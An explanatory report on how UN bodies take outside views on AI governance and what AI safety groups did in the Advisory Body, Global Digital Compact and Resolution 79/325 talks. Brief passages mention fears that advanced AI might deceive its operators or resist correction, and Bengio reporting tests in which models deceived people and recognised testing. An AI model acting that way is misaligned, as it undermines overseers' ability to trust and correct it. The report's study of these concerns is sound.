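# How the United Nations takes outside views on AI, and what AI safety groups have done there

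## The UN bodies that discuss AI and the outside groups that take part

The United Nations (UN) has 193 member states. Since 2023 they have negotiated several texts on artificial intelligence (AI), created a panel of scientists to assess it and held a first UN-wide meeting on how to govern it. Only member states can vote on or adopt UN decisions. Other participants, which the UN calls stakeholders, include charities, universities, companies and engineers' associations. AI safety groups are a small part of these stakeholders. Their main concern is severe harm from advanced AI, including the loss of human control over it, and they want governments to address that danger through international rules.

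### What each body can do

The UN has done most of its negotiating on AI in the General Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has one vote. The Assembly can make recommendations, create UN bodies, call summits and open talks on a treaty, but it cannot make a government pass a law or a company stop training a model.

Unlike the Assembly, the 15-member Security Council can take decisions that bind every member state. But China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each veto them. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by the UN's Scientific Panel that the United States and China account for roughly 75% and 15% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers. So the two governments with the most AI to regulate can each block a binding Council rule on it.

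The Secretary-General, António Guterres, runs the UN's staff and has no vote, but he can issue appeals, convene meetings and make appointments. Johnson's *From AI to ‘killer robots’* traces his appeals for AI rules to a 2017 speech to the General Assembly. In October 2023 he formed a High-level Advisory Body on AI. Its members served in a personal capacity, according to the United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). In July 2026 he proposed a non-binding Child Safety Pledge for AI developers and announced that more than 20 countries had backed his plan for a network to build AI skills and capacity.

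The specialised agencies are separate organisations with their own member governments and budgets. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) writes technical standards, which are voluntary unless a country puts them into law, and hosts the yearly AI for Good summit. UNESCO, the agency for education, science and culture, produced a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in 2021. The opening session in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene* transcript shows that both agencies and the office of the UN's digital envoy do the organising work for the Global Dialogue, the UN's new meeting on AI governance.

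The documents these bodies produce differ in how strongly they bind governments. A treaty binds only the states that ratify it. A General Assembly resolution is a recommendation to governments, but it is final on how the UN itself is organized. For example, the Assembly created the Scientific Panel by adopting Resolution 79/325 on 26 August 2025, according to the United Nations. A declaration is a set of political promises, as is the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, an agreement on digital cooperation. A government that breaks such promises risks embarrassment but not a court case. A co-chairs' summary has the least force, since it is two diplomats' account of a meeting they led and no government has to agree to it.

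Resolutions carry more force than summaries, but it is much harder for a safety group to get its language into a resolution. Diplomats argue over a resolution line by line, and they usually drop a phrase that a few governments dislike. Two co-chairs can put almost any phrase into a summary if enough speakers used it.

The table sets out the main processes. Tanner and colleagues supply most of the dates for 2025 and 2026.

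| Process | Date | Host body | Who decides | How outsiders enter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security Council debates on AI | From July 2023 | Security Council | The Council's 15 members | Invitation to brief the Council |
| Advisory Body | October 2023 to September 2024 | Secretary-General | Its members, who could only advise | Appointment by the Secretary-General |
| Resolutions 78/265 and 78/311 on AI | March and July 2024 | General Assembly | Member states | Private contact with missions |
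| Summit of the Future and Global Digital Compact | September 2024 | General Assembly | Member states | Open calls, consultative status, one-off accreditation |
| Resolution 79/325 | August 2025 | General Assembly | Member states | Consultations, private contact with missions |
| Twenty-year review of the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS) | December 2025 | General Assembly | Member states, by consensus | Consultations |
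| Scientific Panel | First report presented July 2026 | General Assembly | 40 experts, on evidence only | Selection as an individual expert |
| Global Dialogue | 6–7 July 2026, Geneva; May 2027, New York | General Assembly, with ITU, UNESCO and the digital envoy's office | Nobody votes; the co-chairs write a summary | Open calls, attendance as a stakeholder |
| WSIS Forum | 6–10 July 2026, Geneva | ITU, UNESCO and two other UN bodies | Nobody; a forum for discussion | Registration |
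| AI for Good summit | 7–10 July 2026, Geneva | ITU, with Switzerland | Nobody; a forum for discussion | Registration, invitation |
| Autonomous weapons talks | Every year; current mandate runs to 2026 | Parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons | Those states, by consensus | Registration as an observer |

There are also special summits outside this calendar, such as the Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November 2026. The July entries also show that location matters, since an organisation with an office in Geneva could attend three UN gatherings on digital technology in one week of 2026 without flying.

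### How outsiders get in

Consultative status is the oldest and most formal route. The UN Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC) grants it to non-governmental organisations (NGOs) under the rules in ECOSOC (1996). General status is for large organisations that work on most of the Council's agenda, special status is for those with expertise in a few fields, and the Roster is for occasional contributors. Organisations with general or special status can send observers to the public meetings of ECOSOC and its subsidiary bodies, and can submit written statements. The UN circulates these statements in full up to 2,000 words for general status and 500 words for special status. Fewer organisations can speak to the Council, because a committee of governments recommends which of those with general status it should hear, and each gets one statement. Those with special status qualify only where no subsidiary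 body covers their field.

An NGO with status can also name representatives at UN offices, and those representatives can then get badges to enter the buildings, according to *How to Get NGO Voice Heard, Presence Registered, and Expertise Shared*, a guide from CoNGO, an association of such NGOs.

Seeking consultative status mostly takes time, but it also exposes applicants to some politics. ECOSOC's *Resolution 1996/31* (1996) gives member states the power to grant, suspend or withdraw status, and the governments on a 19-member committee examine each applicant's mandate, governance and finances. At one session in mid-2025 the committee had 614 applications before it, according to ECOSOC's *Report of the Committee on Non-Governmental Organizations on its 2025 resumed session* (2025). The committee recommended 170, put off 381 and closed the other 63 because the applicants had not answered its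 questions in time. More than half of the 614 had already waited through at least one earlier session. Successful applicants must then report to the UN every four years. At the same session the committee proposed suspending the status of 204 organisations and withdrawing that of another 239 because of missing reports.

Consultative status helps less with work on AI than one might expect, because the rights it gives apply to ECOSOC. Governments negotiated the Global Digital Compact and Resolution 79/325 in the General Assembly, where the status gives NGOs no right to sit in on the drafting. They still get a UN badge and can register more easily when the Assembly opens a summit to NGOs.

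Organisations without status can sometimes get one-off accreditation, which lapses when the event ends. Before the Summit of the Future in September 2024, the Assembly asked its President to list NGOs, academic institutions and companies that might attend, according to a letter from the President's office at the United Nations (2024). The President customarily shows such a list to member states, any of which can object to a name. Each organisation could register only two people, and registration did not guarantee entry in person, according to the United Nations' *Registration for Ad hoc Specially Accredited Organizations for Summit of the Future* (2024).

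Anyone can answer an open call for written input, and doing so takes only staff time. For the Global Digital Compact, the Future of Life Institute consulted 41 people from 25 organisations online and sent the UN their joint recommendations on AI. The weakness of this route is that so many people use it. Tanner and colleagues report that organisers of the first Global Dialogue received more than 1,500 written submissions, and no official has a duty to act on any of them.

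An invitation lets an outsider speak, and the host decides whom to invite. The Security Council's presidency, for example, chooses outside experts to brief a debate, and UN agencies choose the members of their own advisory bodies. Companies are well represented among those chosen. In July 2026 ITU's Secretary-General helped to launch an AI for Good Global Commission of about 44 members, on which presidents sit alongside executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and the AI developer Anthropic.

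A government can also put an outsider on its national delegation as an adviser. The adviser can then attend meetings restricted to member states, and this is the only way an outsider can speak in a negotiation. But the adviser speaks for the government, on its instructions, and has to keep quiet where it disagrees with the adviser's own organisation.

The remaining route is private contact with missions, the permanent offices that governments keep at the UN in New York and Geneva. Many missions are small, and one diplomat may cover AI along with a dozen other subjects, so outside groups can help by offering a briefing or an analysis of a new draft. This route needs no accreditation and leaves almost no public record. But it requires people who live nearby, understand UN procedure and stay for years, which makes it expensive for a small charity.

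### The safety groups

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American non-profit founded in 2014, is the best known of the groups active at the UN. It says it aims to steer technology towards benefiting life and away from "extreme large-scale risks" (Future of Life Institute, 2024). It has staff who work on US, EU and UN policy, and at the UN it also campaigns on autonomous weapons. The largest known gift it has received came in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, and was worth several hundred million dollars at the time.

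FLI often mentions its formal role in the Secretary-General's 2020 digital cooperation roadmap. It did have one, as a "champion" for AI, though the role was more modest than that title suggests. After a UN panel on digital cooperation published its recommendations in 2019, UN staff contacted member states and over 300 organisations, more than 100 of which sent feedback or volunteered to help, according to the *Roadmap for Digital Cooperation* (United Nations, 2020). Officials formed discussion groups on each set of recommendations and chose champions to lead them based on experience, earlier involvement with the panel, and diversity. The annex lists the AI champions as Finland, France, UNESCO, the UN's data innovation office Global Pulse, the office of the UN official who ran the exercise, and FLI. More than 40 others took part in the AI group as "key constituents", including OpenAI, DeepMind,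 The Future Society and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

So FLI was the only non-governmental champion on AI, and "civil society co-champion", the phrase on its own page about the UN| is fair.

FLI's later accounts slightly overstate its role as a champion. Bello (2026), writing for FLI in *Recommendations for the AI Impact Summit*, says the Secretary-General named FLI to the role in 2021. But the Secretary-General's May 2020 report already mentions the champions, whose task was to run consultations and contribute ideas to that report. FLI did not hold a UN office or a vote.

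The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance is smaller and more specialised. It began in Geneva in 2021 with a broad interest in global catastrophes and narrowed to AI in 2023, according to Digital Watch's *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance*. It mainly works with missions in private, through a three-part briefing series for those in Geneva, courses in English and French for those in New York, live demonstrations of AI models, and workshops for diplomats who were negotiating the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. It also privately supports individual policymakers. By July 2022 it had received $820,000 from the Future Fund and over $380,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to the EA Forum's *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance*. The Future Fund was the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed that November.

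The Future Society, a non-profit with staff in the United States and Europe, has advised governments since 2014. On Idealist's page *The Future Society*, it describes its mission as aligning AI "through better governance". InfluenceWatch's *The Future Society*, a profile by a conservative watchdog, puts its 2021 revenue at $755,388, far less than the policy budget of any large AI company.

The other three groups are younger. The French Center for AI Safety, or CeSIA, is based in Paris. The Paris Peace Forum (2025) presented a proposal by CeSIA, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and several universities for countries to develop advanced AI together. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, leads the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, a membership body for researchers. AI Safety Connect arranges meetings between diplomats, researchers and companies alongside AI summits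 and the General Assembly. One of its founders, Nicolas Miailhe, also co-founded The Future Society.

That last overlap is typical. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who co-founded FLI, is also the main donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund. When several safety groups ask the UN for the same thing, a diplomat should not count each one as an independent opinion.

None of the six is among the 170 organisations that the NGO committee recommended for consultative status in mid-2025, or among the 258 new applicants in ECOSOC's *Information Note for Participants* (2025). Any of them could have gained status in another year, so their status is unconfirmed. They do not need it to be active at the UN, because many of the routes above are open to groups without it.

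These groups fear that developers will build AI systems more capable than people at most tasks before anyone knows how to make such systems reliably do what people intend. A system with the wrong goals might deceive its operators or resist correction, and if it were capable enough, nobody could take control back. The groups also worry about people using a powerful model to make a biological weapon or attack a power grid. The UN itself now uses some of this language. The Scientific Panel warned in 2026 that AI could cause catastrophic harm "either on its own or due to malicious users", and Bengio, who co-chairs it, told the Global Dialogue that tests had shown that models could deceive people and recognise when they were being tested.

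The case for international rules starts with competition. A company that pauses to run more tests may lose its lead to a rival, and a country that imposes strict rules may see development move elsewhere, so each has a reason to wait for the others. Harm from a model also would not stop at the border of the country that built it. Most governments have no leading developer to regulate and little say in the groups where richer countries discuss AI. The UN's Advisory Body counted 118 countries in its report that belonged to none of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN. For those governments, the UN is the obvious place to ask for protection. AI is concentrated in the United States and China, which makes other countries want rules but also lets those two decline them. Safety groups that work at the UN hope that agreement among the other countries would still put pressure on the two, or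 at least give them a text to sign when they change their minds.

### Presence, wording and decisions

People who write about lobbying, and lobbyists who write to their donors, tend not to distinguish between a group being present at a UN process, having its wording adopted, and changing a decision.

Attendance lists, transcripts and published submissions show whether a group took part. Tracing adopted wording to a group is harder, because similar language can come from many sources. Suppose a safety group asks in April for independent evaluation of AI models, meaning tests by people who do not answer to the developer, and the phrase appears in the July draft of a resolution. Three governments may have asked for it in March, or it may have come from an earlier UN text that both the group and the drafters had read. Crediting the group requires the dates, the successive drafts, and preferably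 a negotiator who remembers where the phrase came from.

Showing that a group changed a decision is harder still, because it requires some reason to think that governments would otherwise have acted differently. The best evidence available is usually testimony from the people who negotiated, and a diplomat's word is worth more than that of the group that wants the credit. Influence can also be missed, because if a group privately persuades a mission to drop a bad paragraph, the final text won't show it.

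Some of the effects that groups hope for go beyond the wording of UN texts. In an early fundraising appeal, the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance listed finding allies, changing how policymakers talk about risk, and creating global reference points that would help campaigners in national capitals. A UN document with no legal force could have all of these effects, but the evidence would have to come from the capitals.

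In his 2020 roadmap, the Secretary-General proposed a multi-stakeholder advisory body on AI, which he created three years later. FLI led the discussion group on AI jointly with two governments and three UN offices. Dozens of others contributed, and the Secretary-General thanked the discussion groups collectively for their advice. Without a draft or a participant's account that ties the proposal to FLI, there is evidence that FLI took part, but not that it influenced the proposal.

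## From consultation to negotiated text, 2023 to 2025

Between October 2023 and August 2025, the UN asked a group of experts how the world should govern AI, put two of their ideas into a political agreement, and spent most of a year negotiating the details. Safety groups submitted proposals throughout, but they had less opportunity to speak as governments made commitments and diplomats settled the wording.

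### The Advisory Body

The Secretary-General gave his High-level Advisory Body on AI twelve months from 26 October 2023. He chose its 39 members, who came from 33 countries, out of more than 2,000 nominations, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. The members finished an interim report in under two months, consulted people for five months, and wrote the final report in under three.

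At least two members, Jaan Tallinn of FLI and Professor Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, were close to the safety groups. Zeng had signed a 2023 statement from the Center for AI Safety that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Other members came from industry and government, such as Google's James Manyika and the former Spanish official Carme Artigas, who both appear in GZERO Media's *Global researchers sign new pact to make AI a “global public good”*.

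Tallinn and Zeng were two of 39 members, so they could raise a subject but couldn't win a vote on it by themselves. According to the United Nations, the final report is a "majority consensus" that no member had to endorse in full. Nobody can therefore trace a passage on catastrophic risk to either of them from the text alone.

The United Nations' *UN Secretary-General’s High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence Releases Proposals* (2024) lists more than 2,000 participants in the body's consultations, 18 detailed discussions of single issues, and over 250 written submissions from some 150 organisations and 100 individuals. Anyone could comment on the interim report through an English-only online form until 31 March 2024, according to eTrade for all's *Interim Report*. In *AI Is Not a Unitary Actor*, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2024) complained that each answer was limited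 to 3,000 characters. She repeated herself on purpose because she expected officials to divide the answers among subcommittees.

Apollo Research, which then described itself as a non-profit testing AI models for dangerous abilities such as deception, dated its proposal 30 March. The main request in Apollo Research's *Interim Report* (2024) was a UN AI Observatory with three jobs:

- It would develop the science of evaluations, meaning the methods for measuring what a model can do, what it tends to do, and how reliably it does what people intend. The observatory would host a yearly conference and help researchers to find funding and computing power.
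- It would connect national testing bodies, such as the AI safety institutes that Britain and Japan had set up, through a protected channel for sharing findings.
- It would track harms, near misses and other incidents across borders.

Apollo wanted coordination because countries might disagree, for example, about how much a company can change a released model before having to retest it, and a careless company could take advantage of the laxest definition. The group also wanted testing to continue after release, because a model that gains access to the internet can do things it could not do when its developer first tested it, even if the model itself has not changed.

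This was a modest request by the field's standards. Apollo called the observatory's remit "light-touch", and the observatory would have had no power to inspect a company or stop a release.

Others with similar concerns also commented. Bradford Saad wrote *Input to UN Interim Report on Governing AI for Humanity* for Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, with help from the philosophers Andreas Mogensen and Jeff Sebo.

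The Advisory Body published its final report on 19 September 2024, with seven recommendations:

1. An international scientific panel on AI.
2. A regular policy dialogue at the UN.
3. An exchange on technical standards.
4. A network to build countries' AI skills and capacity.
5. A global fund for AI.
6. A framework for AI data.
7. A small AI office in the UN Secretariat.

The scientific panel would write yearly reports on AI capabilities, risks and trends, and extra reports when new risks appeared. This overlaps with Apollo's interest in better science. The Advisory Body's interim report had also listed functions including monitoring risks, reporting incidents, coordinating emergency responses and holding actors to agreed norms. Apollo had asked the Advisory Body to build on part of this draft, but none of the seven final recommendations set up a body to test models or collect incident reports.

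Some safety groups wanted a much stronger institution. In its *FLI AI Summit Recommendations* (2023), written for the British government's AI Safety Summit, the Future of Life Institute asked governments to start work on a blueprint for a global agency that would coordinate the governance of advanced AI, advise on safety standards and ensure that countries followed them. The Advisory Body considered an international AI agency and decided not to recommend one. However, its final report suggested that governments might need an institution with powers to monitor, verify and enforce if the risks became more serious and more concentrated.

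Supporters of an agency could quote that passage to show that a UN body took the idea seriously, while a government that disliked the idea could reply that the condition in the passage had not yet been met.

### The Global Digital Compact

Governments could ignore the Advisory Body's report. Its supporters needed the General Assembly to set up anything the report proposed. The Assembly was already negotiating the Global Digital Compact, which covered AI along with internet access, data and online safety.

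Work on the Compact had begun with an open call for input. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) sent its *Submission to the Global Digital Compact* (2023) to Amandeep Singh Gill, the Secretary-General's envoy on technology, in March 2023. FLI's separate joint submission, from the 41 people it had consulted, sorted its proposals by who should carry them out: the UN, regulators, independent third parties, and the companies that design and deploy AI. Its themes included transparency, accountability, fairness and shared prosperity. These are standard topics in AI ethics, so governments did not need FLI to suggest them.

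The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance wrote its submission after holding three workshops with diplomats, UN staff, academics and companies, and then reading what other organisations had submitted by the end of January 2023. It designed the submission to be "maximally complementary" to the rest, which saved officials from reading the same points again. This should also make the institute's influence easier to detect, because a proposal that nobody else has made has fewer possible sources.

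The Secretary-General published his own ideas in May 2023 in the United Nations' *A Global Digital Compact* (2023), which named AI as one of three areas in urgent need of cooperation. Submissions had gone to UN officials until then, but governments now took over the drafting. The ambassadors of Sweden and Zambia served as co-facilitators, the diplomats who run a negotiation and write its drafts. In April 2024 they issued a zero draft, the UN's term for a first negotiating text, and revised it several times over the following months. Outside groups could comment on the drafts but could not join the member states' negotiations.

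The zero draft of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* opened with the benefits of digital technology, followed by a promise to "anticipate and mitigate risks". By August 2024 the drafts also included a scientific panel to assess AI risks every year.

The Advisory Body released its final report only three days before the Assembly adopted the Compact on 22 September, and drafts had included the panel well before then. An entry in the OECD's *UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence (HLAB-AI)* (2025) nevertheless describes the seven recommendations as an inspiration to the governments that adopted the Compact. The interim report of December 2023 is a more plausible source for the panel, because it recommended something similar before the first draft. But many people were proposing an AI version of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC)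 by then, so the idea may have come from elsewhere.

The adopted Compact committed the UN to creating the panel and starting a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. In a brief and balanced passage on risk, governments agreed that they needed to "assess and address the potential impact, opportunities and risks of AI systems", as quoted in The Irish Times' *A global pact to keep AI in check* (2024). The Compact applied only to non-military AI, and it left the panel's membership and procedures for later talks.

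#### A proposal for two reports

Before governments had finished the Compact, a group of researchers tried to influence what kind of panel it would create. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative held a private workshop in July 2024. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024), published on 27 August, made proposals based on the workshop. Its 24 authors included Konrad Seifert and Maxime Stauffer, who founded the Simon Institute.

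They started from the view that no single report could do everything governments wanted. If it covered only the dangers of the most advanced models, many countries would lose interest, because they worried more about missing the benefits of AI. Covering everything would give governments more to argue about and delay the report. A report that used only peer-reviewed research would be rigorous but out of date, since companies hold much of the newest evidence and do not publish all of it.

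After its 2023 summit, Britain commissioned a scientific report on advanced AI, led by Yoshua Bengio. The report appeared quickly and covered the main risks, but only a few dozen countries took part, most of them rich. Ireland's representative complained in a short dissent that its tone was "excessively negative".

Pouget and colleagues recommended two reports. The UN would run a broad one, covering benefits as well as risks, with governments closely involved. The model was the IPCC, where government representatives approve each line of the summary for policymakers. That process usually takes five to seven years, but they accepted a slow UN report because they thought governments act on findings they have helped to write. Independent scientists would write the other report, on advanced AI alone, at least once a year, and governments would have little say over its content. An organisation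 other than the UN would host it. Pouget and colleagues considered the network of AI safety institutes, the OECD and the International Science Council, and found a serious weakness in each.

They also looked at the UN's committee on atomic radiation, which the General Assembly appoints. Governments supply data and comment on drafts but do not approve the reports. The authors thought this lighter arrangement would suit AI less well, because radiation science is fairly stable and AI is tied to economic and military rivalry.

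Governments chose something close to the arrangement the paper had advised against. The panel they eventually created is made up of scientists appointed by the Assembly, covers a broad subject, and publishes a yearly report without needing governments to approve the text. The paper had briefly allowed for this outcome, saying that a scientific report led by the UN was probably the best option if there could be only one process. But its main advice to the UN had no visible effect on the panel's design.

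Four days after the Assembly adopted the Compact, 21 researchers and technology policy specialists signed the Manhattan Declaration in New York, calling for inclusive scientific work on AI's capabilities and risks. Bengio and Alondra Nelson, a member of the Advisory Body, sponsored it, and GZERO Media reports that officials from Alibaba, IBM and the Center for AI Safety also signed. The declaration came too late to change the Compact, but it shows that safety researchers and members of the Advisory Body were working together before the talks on the panel began.

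### Negotiating Resolution 79/325

In November 2024 the President of the General Assembly asked the ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain, Maritza Chan Valverde and Héctor José Gómez Hernández, to lead the talks on the panel and the dialogue. Outside groups could send written input from 1 to 21 February 2025. The United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* lists twelve sessions with member states between January and June, and two with stakeholders, on 18 February and 2 April. After 2 April, outside groups had to rely on letters and private conversations. On 4 April a group of organisations sent the ambassadors one such letter, ARTICLE 19's *Written Follow-Up from 2 April 2025 UN Stakeholder Consultation* (2025).

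The earliest paper was the most ambitious about risk. The United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), which the co-facilitators published on 28 February, would have had the panel assess AI's "opportunities, capabilities, impacts and risks", look ahead to where the technology was going, and give early warnings about fast-moving developments. A safety group could have written that list, but the co-facilitators presented it as a summary of two consultations with member states, with one stakeholder session in between. The Advisory Body had also proposed yearly reports on capabilities and special reports on new risks.

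#### Who would sit on the panel

The zero draft of 19 March divided the panel into two committees. CADE, a project that follows digital diplomacy for civil society, summarises the plan in *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025). The Secretary-General would appoint a committee of 20 experts to oversee the panel's work, and the General Assembly would elect an advisory committee of 40 people to contribute to it.

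The first revision, on 15 May, merged the two into one panel of 40 and added an Independent Appointment Committee to choose its members. Member states would nominate ten people to that committee and the Secretary-General would appoint ten more, according to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025). A new "Plenary on AI", a permanent body under the General Assembly, would elect the ten government nominees and discuss the panel's work twice a year.

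On 4 June, less than three weeks after the appointment committee and the plenary entered the draft, the co-facilitators issued a second revision that removed both. The Secretary-General would instead recommend 40 people for the Assembly to appoint, and the committee was not restored later. In their covering letter, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) wrote that they had based the revision on member states' edits and their own compromises. Global Partners Digital (2025), a human rights group, had welcomed the committee as an improvement and called the second revision "a clear regression".

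After that, delegations argued about limits on the Secretary-General's choice. The third revision, on 24 June, allowed no more than two members of the same nationality and barred UN employees. The fourth, on 17 July, replaced the nationality limit with a limit of two members from the same organisation. It also removed an instruction to consider nominations from member states and others. The final text has both limits and an instruction to give "due consideration" to nominations from member states, but it no longer mentions nominations from anyone else.

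The nationality limit means a panel of 40 must include people from at least 20 countries. The United States and China can have at most two members each, however much of the world's AI they develop. The affiliation limit restricts companies less, since two employees of the same developer could still serve. Member states gained most from the last round of changes, because the text explicitly mentioned them after outside nominators had lost their mention.

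#### What the panel could study

The zero draft included the word "capabilities", but CADE's account of the first revision mentions only "opportunities, risks, and impacts", and later versions kept that list. Governments held five readings of the zero draft before the first revision, so they are the most likely source of the change, although the published drafts do not show which delegation was behind each edit.

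The second revision of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025) added other limits. The panel's yearly report had to be "non-prescriptive", so it could inform policy but not recommend any. The text no longer included the horizon scanning and early warnings from the February paper. This left the panel to review existing research and write one report a year, with shorter briefs on particular themes when it thought they were necessary.

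The panel can therefore report that models deceive their operators, but it cannot advise governments to ban such models. It also has no mandate to run its own tests. This is a loss for safety groups that wanted the UN to examine models, but a smaller one for those that mainly wanted an authoritative account of the evidence.

Losing the word "capabilities" probably mattered less, because the panel can hardly assess the risk that someone will use a model to make a weapon without asking what the model can do. In 2026 the panel warned of catastrophic harm, even though its mandate mentions only "risks".

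Governments also excluded military AI, tightening the exclusion over successive drafts. The February paper did not mention military uses. The second revision only recalled that the Compact applied to the non-military domain. The third stated that the resolution did not touch the development or use of AI for military purposes. The fourth extended the limit to "the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue", and that wording is in the final resolution. The panel therefore cannot assess autonomous weapons, and governments that want to discuss them have to do so elsewhere. The resolution does not draw a line between military and civilian AI. A model that can find weaknesses in software is useful to both a hospital's security team and an army, and the text gives the panel no way to decide whether such a model counts as military.

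Governments broadened the Global Dialogue while they narrowed the panel. The third revision added open-source software, open data and open AI models to the Dialogue's topics, and expanded the item on helping developing countries to build skills and computing power. "Safe, secure and trustworthy" AI headed the list from the second revision onwards, but the Assembly had already used that phrase in its resolution of March 2024, so it was not a new gain for anyone in 2025.

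#### What would follow the dialogue

A separate dispute concerned whether all this talking should end in another negotiated text. The proposals changed with nearly every draft:

| Draft | What governments would produce on AI governance |
|---|---|
| First revision, 15 May | A declaration for the General Assembly to adopt |
| Second revision, 4 June | A chapter in the 2027 review of the Compact |
| Third revision, 24 June | A General Assembly resolution |
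| Fourth revision, 17 July | A negotiated declaration, which stakeholders could also endorse |
| Final text, 26 August | "Common understandings", reached through consultations |

The idea of a resolution "proved to be a contentious point", according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025). On 17 July Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández put the fourth revision under silence procedure, which meant it would go through unless a delegation objected by 1 p.m. the next day. At least one delegation probably did, because a fifth revision followed on 1 August, according to *AI Governance Cooperation* (2025), a copy of the UN's list of documents. CADE describes the weaker ending as the most significant difference between the fourth revision and the adopted text.

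For safety groups, this was arguably the most important change of the summer. Rules on dangerous AI need a text that governments have negotiated, and the fourth revision would have started work on one and let outside groups add their names to it. Under the final version, the co-chairs of the 2027 Dialogue will hold consultations among governments and take "contributions from other stakeholders" into account. Any understandings they reach will go to the review of the Compact later that year. Safety groups can still try to get independent evaluation or capability thresholds into these understandings, which will carry less weight than a declaration or a resolution.

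The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote on 26 August 2025, so no government had to record its support or opposition. When the people leading the negotiations want to avoid a vote, a few determined delegations can weaken a phrase, which helps to explain the wording of the drafts.

Funding was also modest. In its *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the UN General Assembly told the Secretary-General to support both bodies "within existing resources". It invited voluntary contributions from governments, companies and foundations, provided the contributions were public. Governments can decide during the 2027 review whether to continue either body.

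### One submission compared with the drafts

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which had co-hosted the 2024 workshop, sent its own proposal during these talks. The initiative is a university research programme and does not campaign, but it asked for several things that safety groups also want. *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) responded to the zero draft on 28 April 2025, so readers can compare its requests with the text before and after.

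| Subject | Zero draft, 19 March | Morse and colleagues, 28 April | Second revision, 4 June | Final text, 26 August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subjects of assessment | "opportunities, risks, capabilities, and impacts" | The same subjects, with a working group on the capabilities and risks of advanced AI | "opportunities, risks, and impacts" | "opportunities, risks and impacts" |
| Detail on risk | No detailed mandate | A definition of risk that includes "loss of control", and possible thresholds for capabilities and risk | None | None |
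| Working groups | The experts would create them | Four, named in the resolution | No mention | The panel may create them as needed |
| Conflicts of interest | Experts must disclose them | No current ties to industry or government for members of the expert committee | Candidates "encouraged" to disclose them | Candidates must disclose them |
| Reports | One a year, among other "timely and responsive outputs" | One a year, with half-yearly reports from each working group | One a year, plus thematic briefs | One a year, plus thematic briefs |
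| Role of governments | The Assembly elects 40 advisers | A council of 40 states approves the experts and the yearly report | The Assembly appoints all 40 members | The Assembly appoints all 40 members |

Nearly all the parts of the proposal that reached the final resolution were already in the zero draft, including a yearly report, its presentation to the Global Dialogue, and the disclosure of interests. The parts that Morse and colleagues added were left out. Governments did not name any working groups, define risk or mention thresholds. The phrase "loss of control" does not appear in the February paper, in any revision from the second onwards, or in the final text.

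The proposal for a council of 40 states also failed. Morse and colleagues had wanted the council to approve the yearly report, by consensus if possible and otherwise by a two-thirds majority. States could have added dissenting footnotes, but would have needed two-thirds support to change the wording. They hoped that governments would take a report more seriously if they helped approve it, and that the voting rule would stop a single government from blocking publication, as it can at the IPCC. Governments kept the power to appoint the panel's members but have no vote on what those members write. Losing on this point may have helped safety groups, because a council could have softened a warning about the leading developers' models if enough of its members disliked it.

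The zero draft required experts to disclose conflicts of interest. Morse and colleagues wanted to exclude anyone whom a company or government currently employed or paid substantially, but they would have allowed up to three people with industry ties in each working group, because companies know most about their own models. The second revision instead weakened the zero draft's requirement, only encouraging disclosure, but the third made disclosure mandatory again.

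It is unclear whether outside pressure caused that reversal. Global Partners Digital criticised the second revision on 17 June, a week before the third came out, but governments had also discussed the second revision on 11 June, and several actors could have asked for the change. The requirement had also been in the zero draft, so the co-facilitators could have restored it without being asked. The stricter rule, a ban on current ties, appears in none of the later drafts.

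The word "capabilities" was in the co-facilitators' February paper and in the Advisory Body's recommendations months before Morse and colleagues wrote the Oxford proposal. Governments did not keep the word in the final resolution. If they had, a reader who compared only the resolution with the proposal might have attributed it to the proposal's influence.

Their request on loss of control is easier to judge, since governments did not adopt it. Under Resolution 79/325, the panel could still study the subject as one of AI's "risks" or set up a working group on it. Whether it did would depend on the 40 people the Assembly appointed.

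## The scientific panel and the experts on it

Resolution 79/325 gave the Scientific Panel a short mandate, so its 40 members had wide discretion over what to study. Because they serve as individuals, no safety group could send a representative. A group could encourage sympathetic researchers to apply, or could publish work that the Panel might cite.

### Selection and appointment

António Guterres held an open call for candidates from 25 September to 31 October 2025. CADE's *Launch of open call for Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* lists AI safety among the core fields he was looking for, along with machine learning and robotics. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*, so about one applicant in 65 got a seat.

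Guterres said in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that ITU, UNESCO and the UN's digital office reviewed the candidates. He announced his 40 choices on 4 February 2026, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*.

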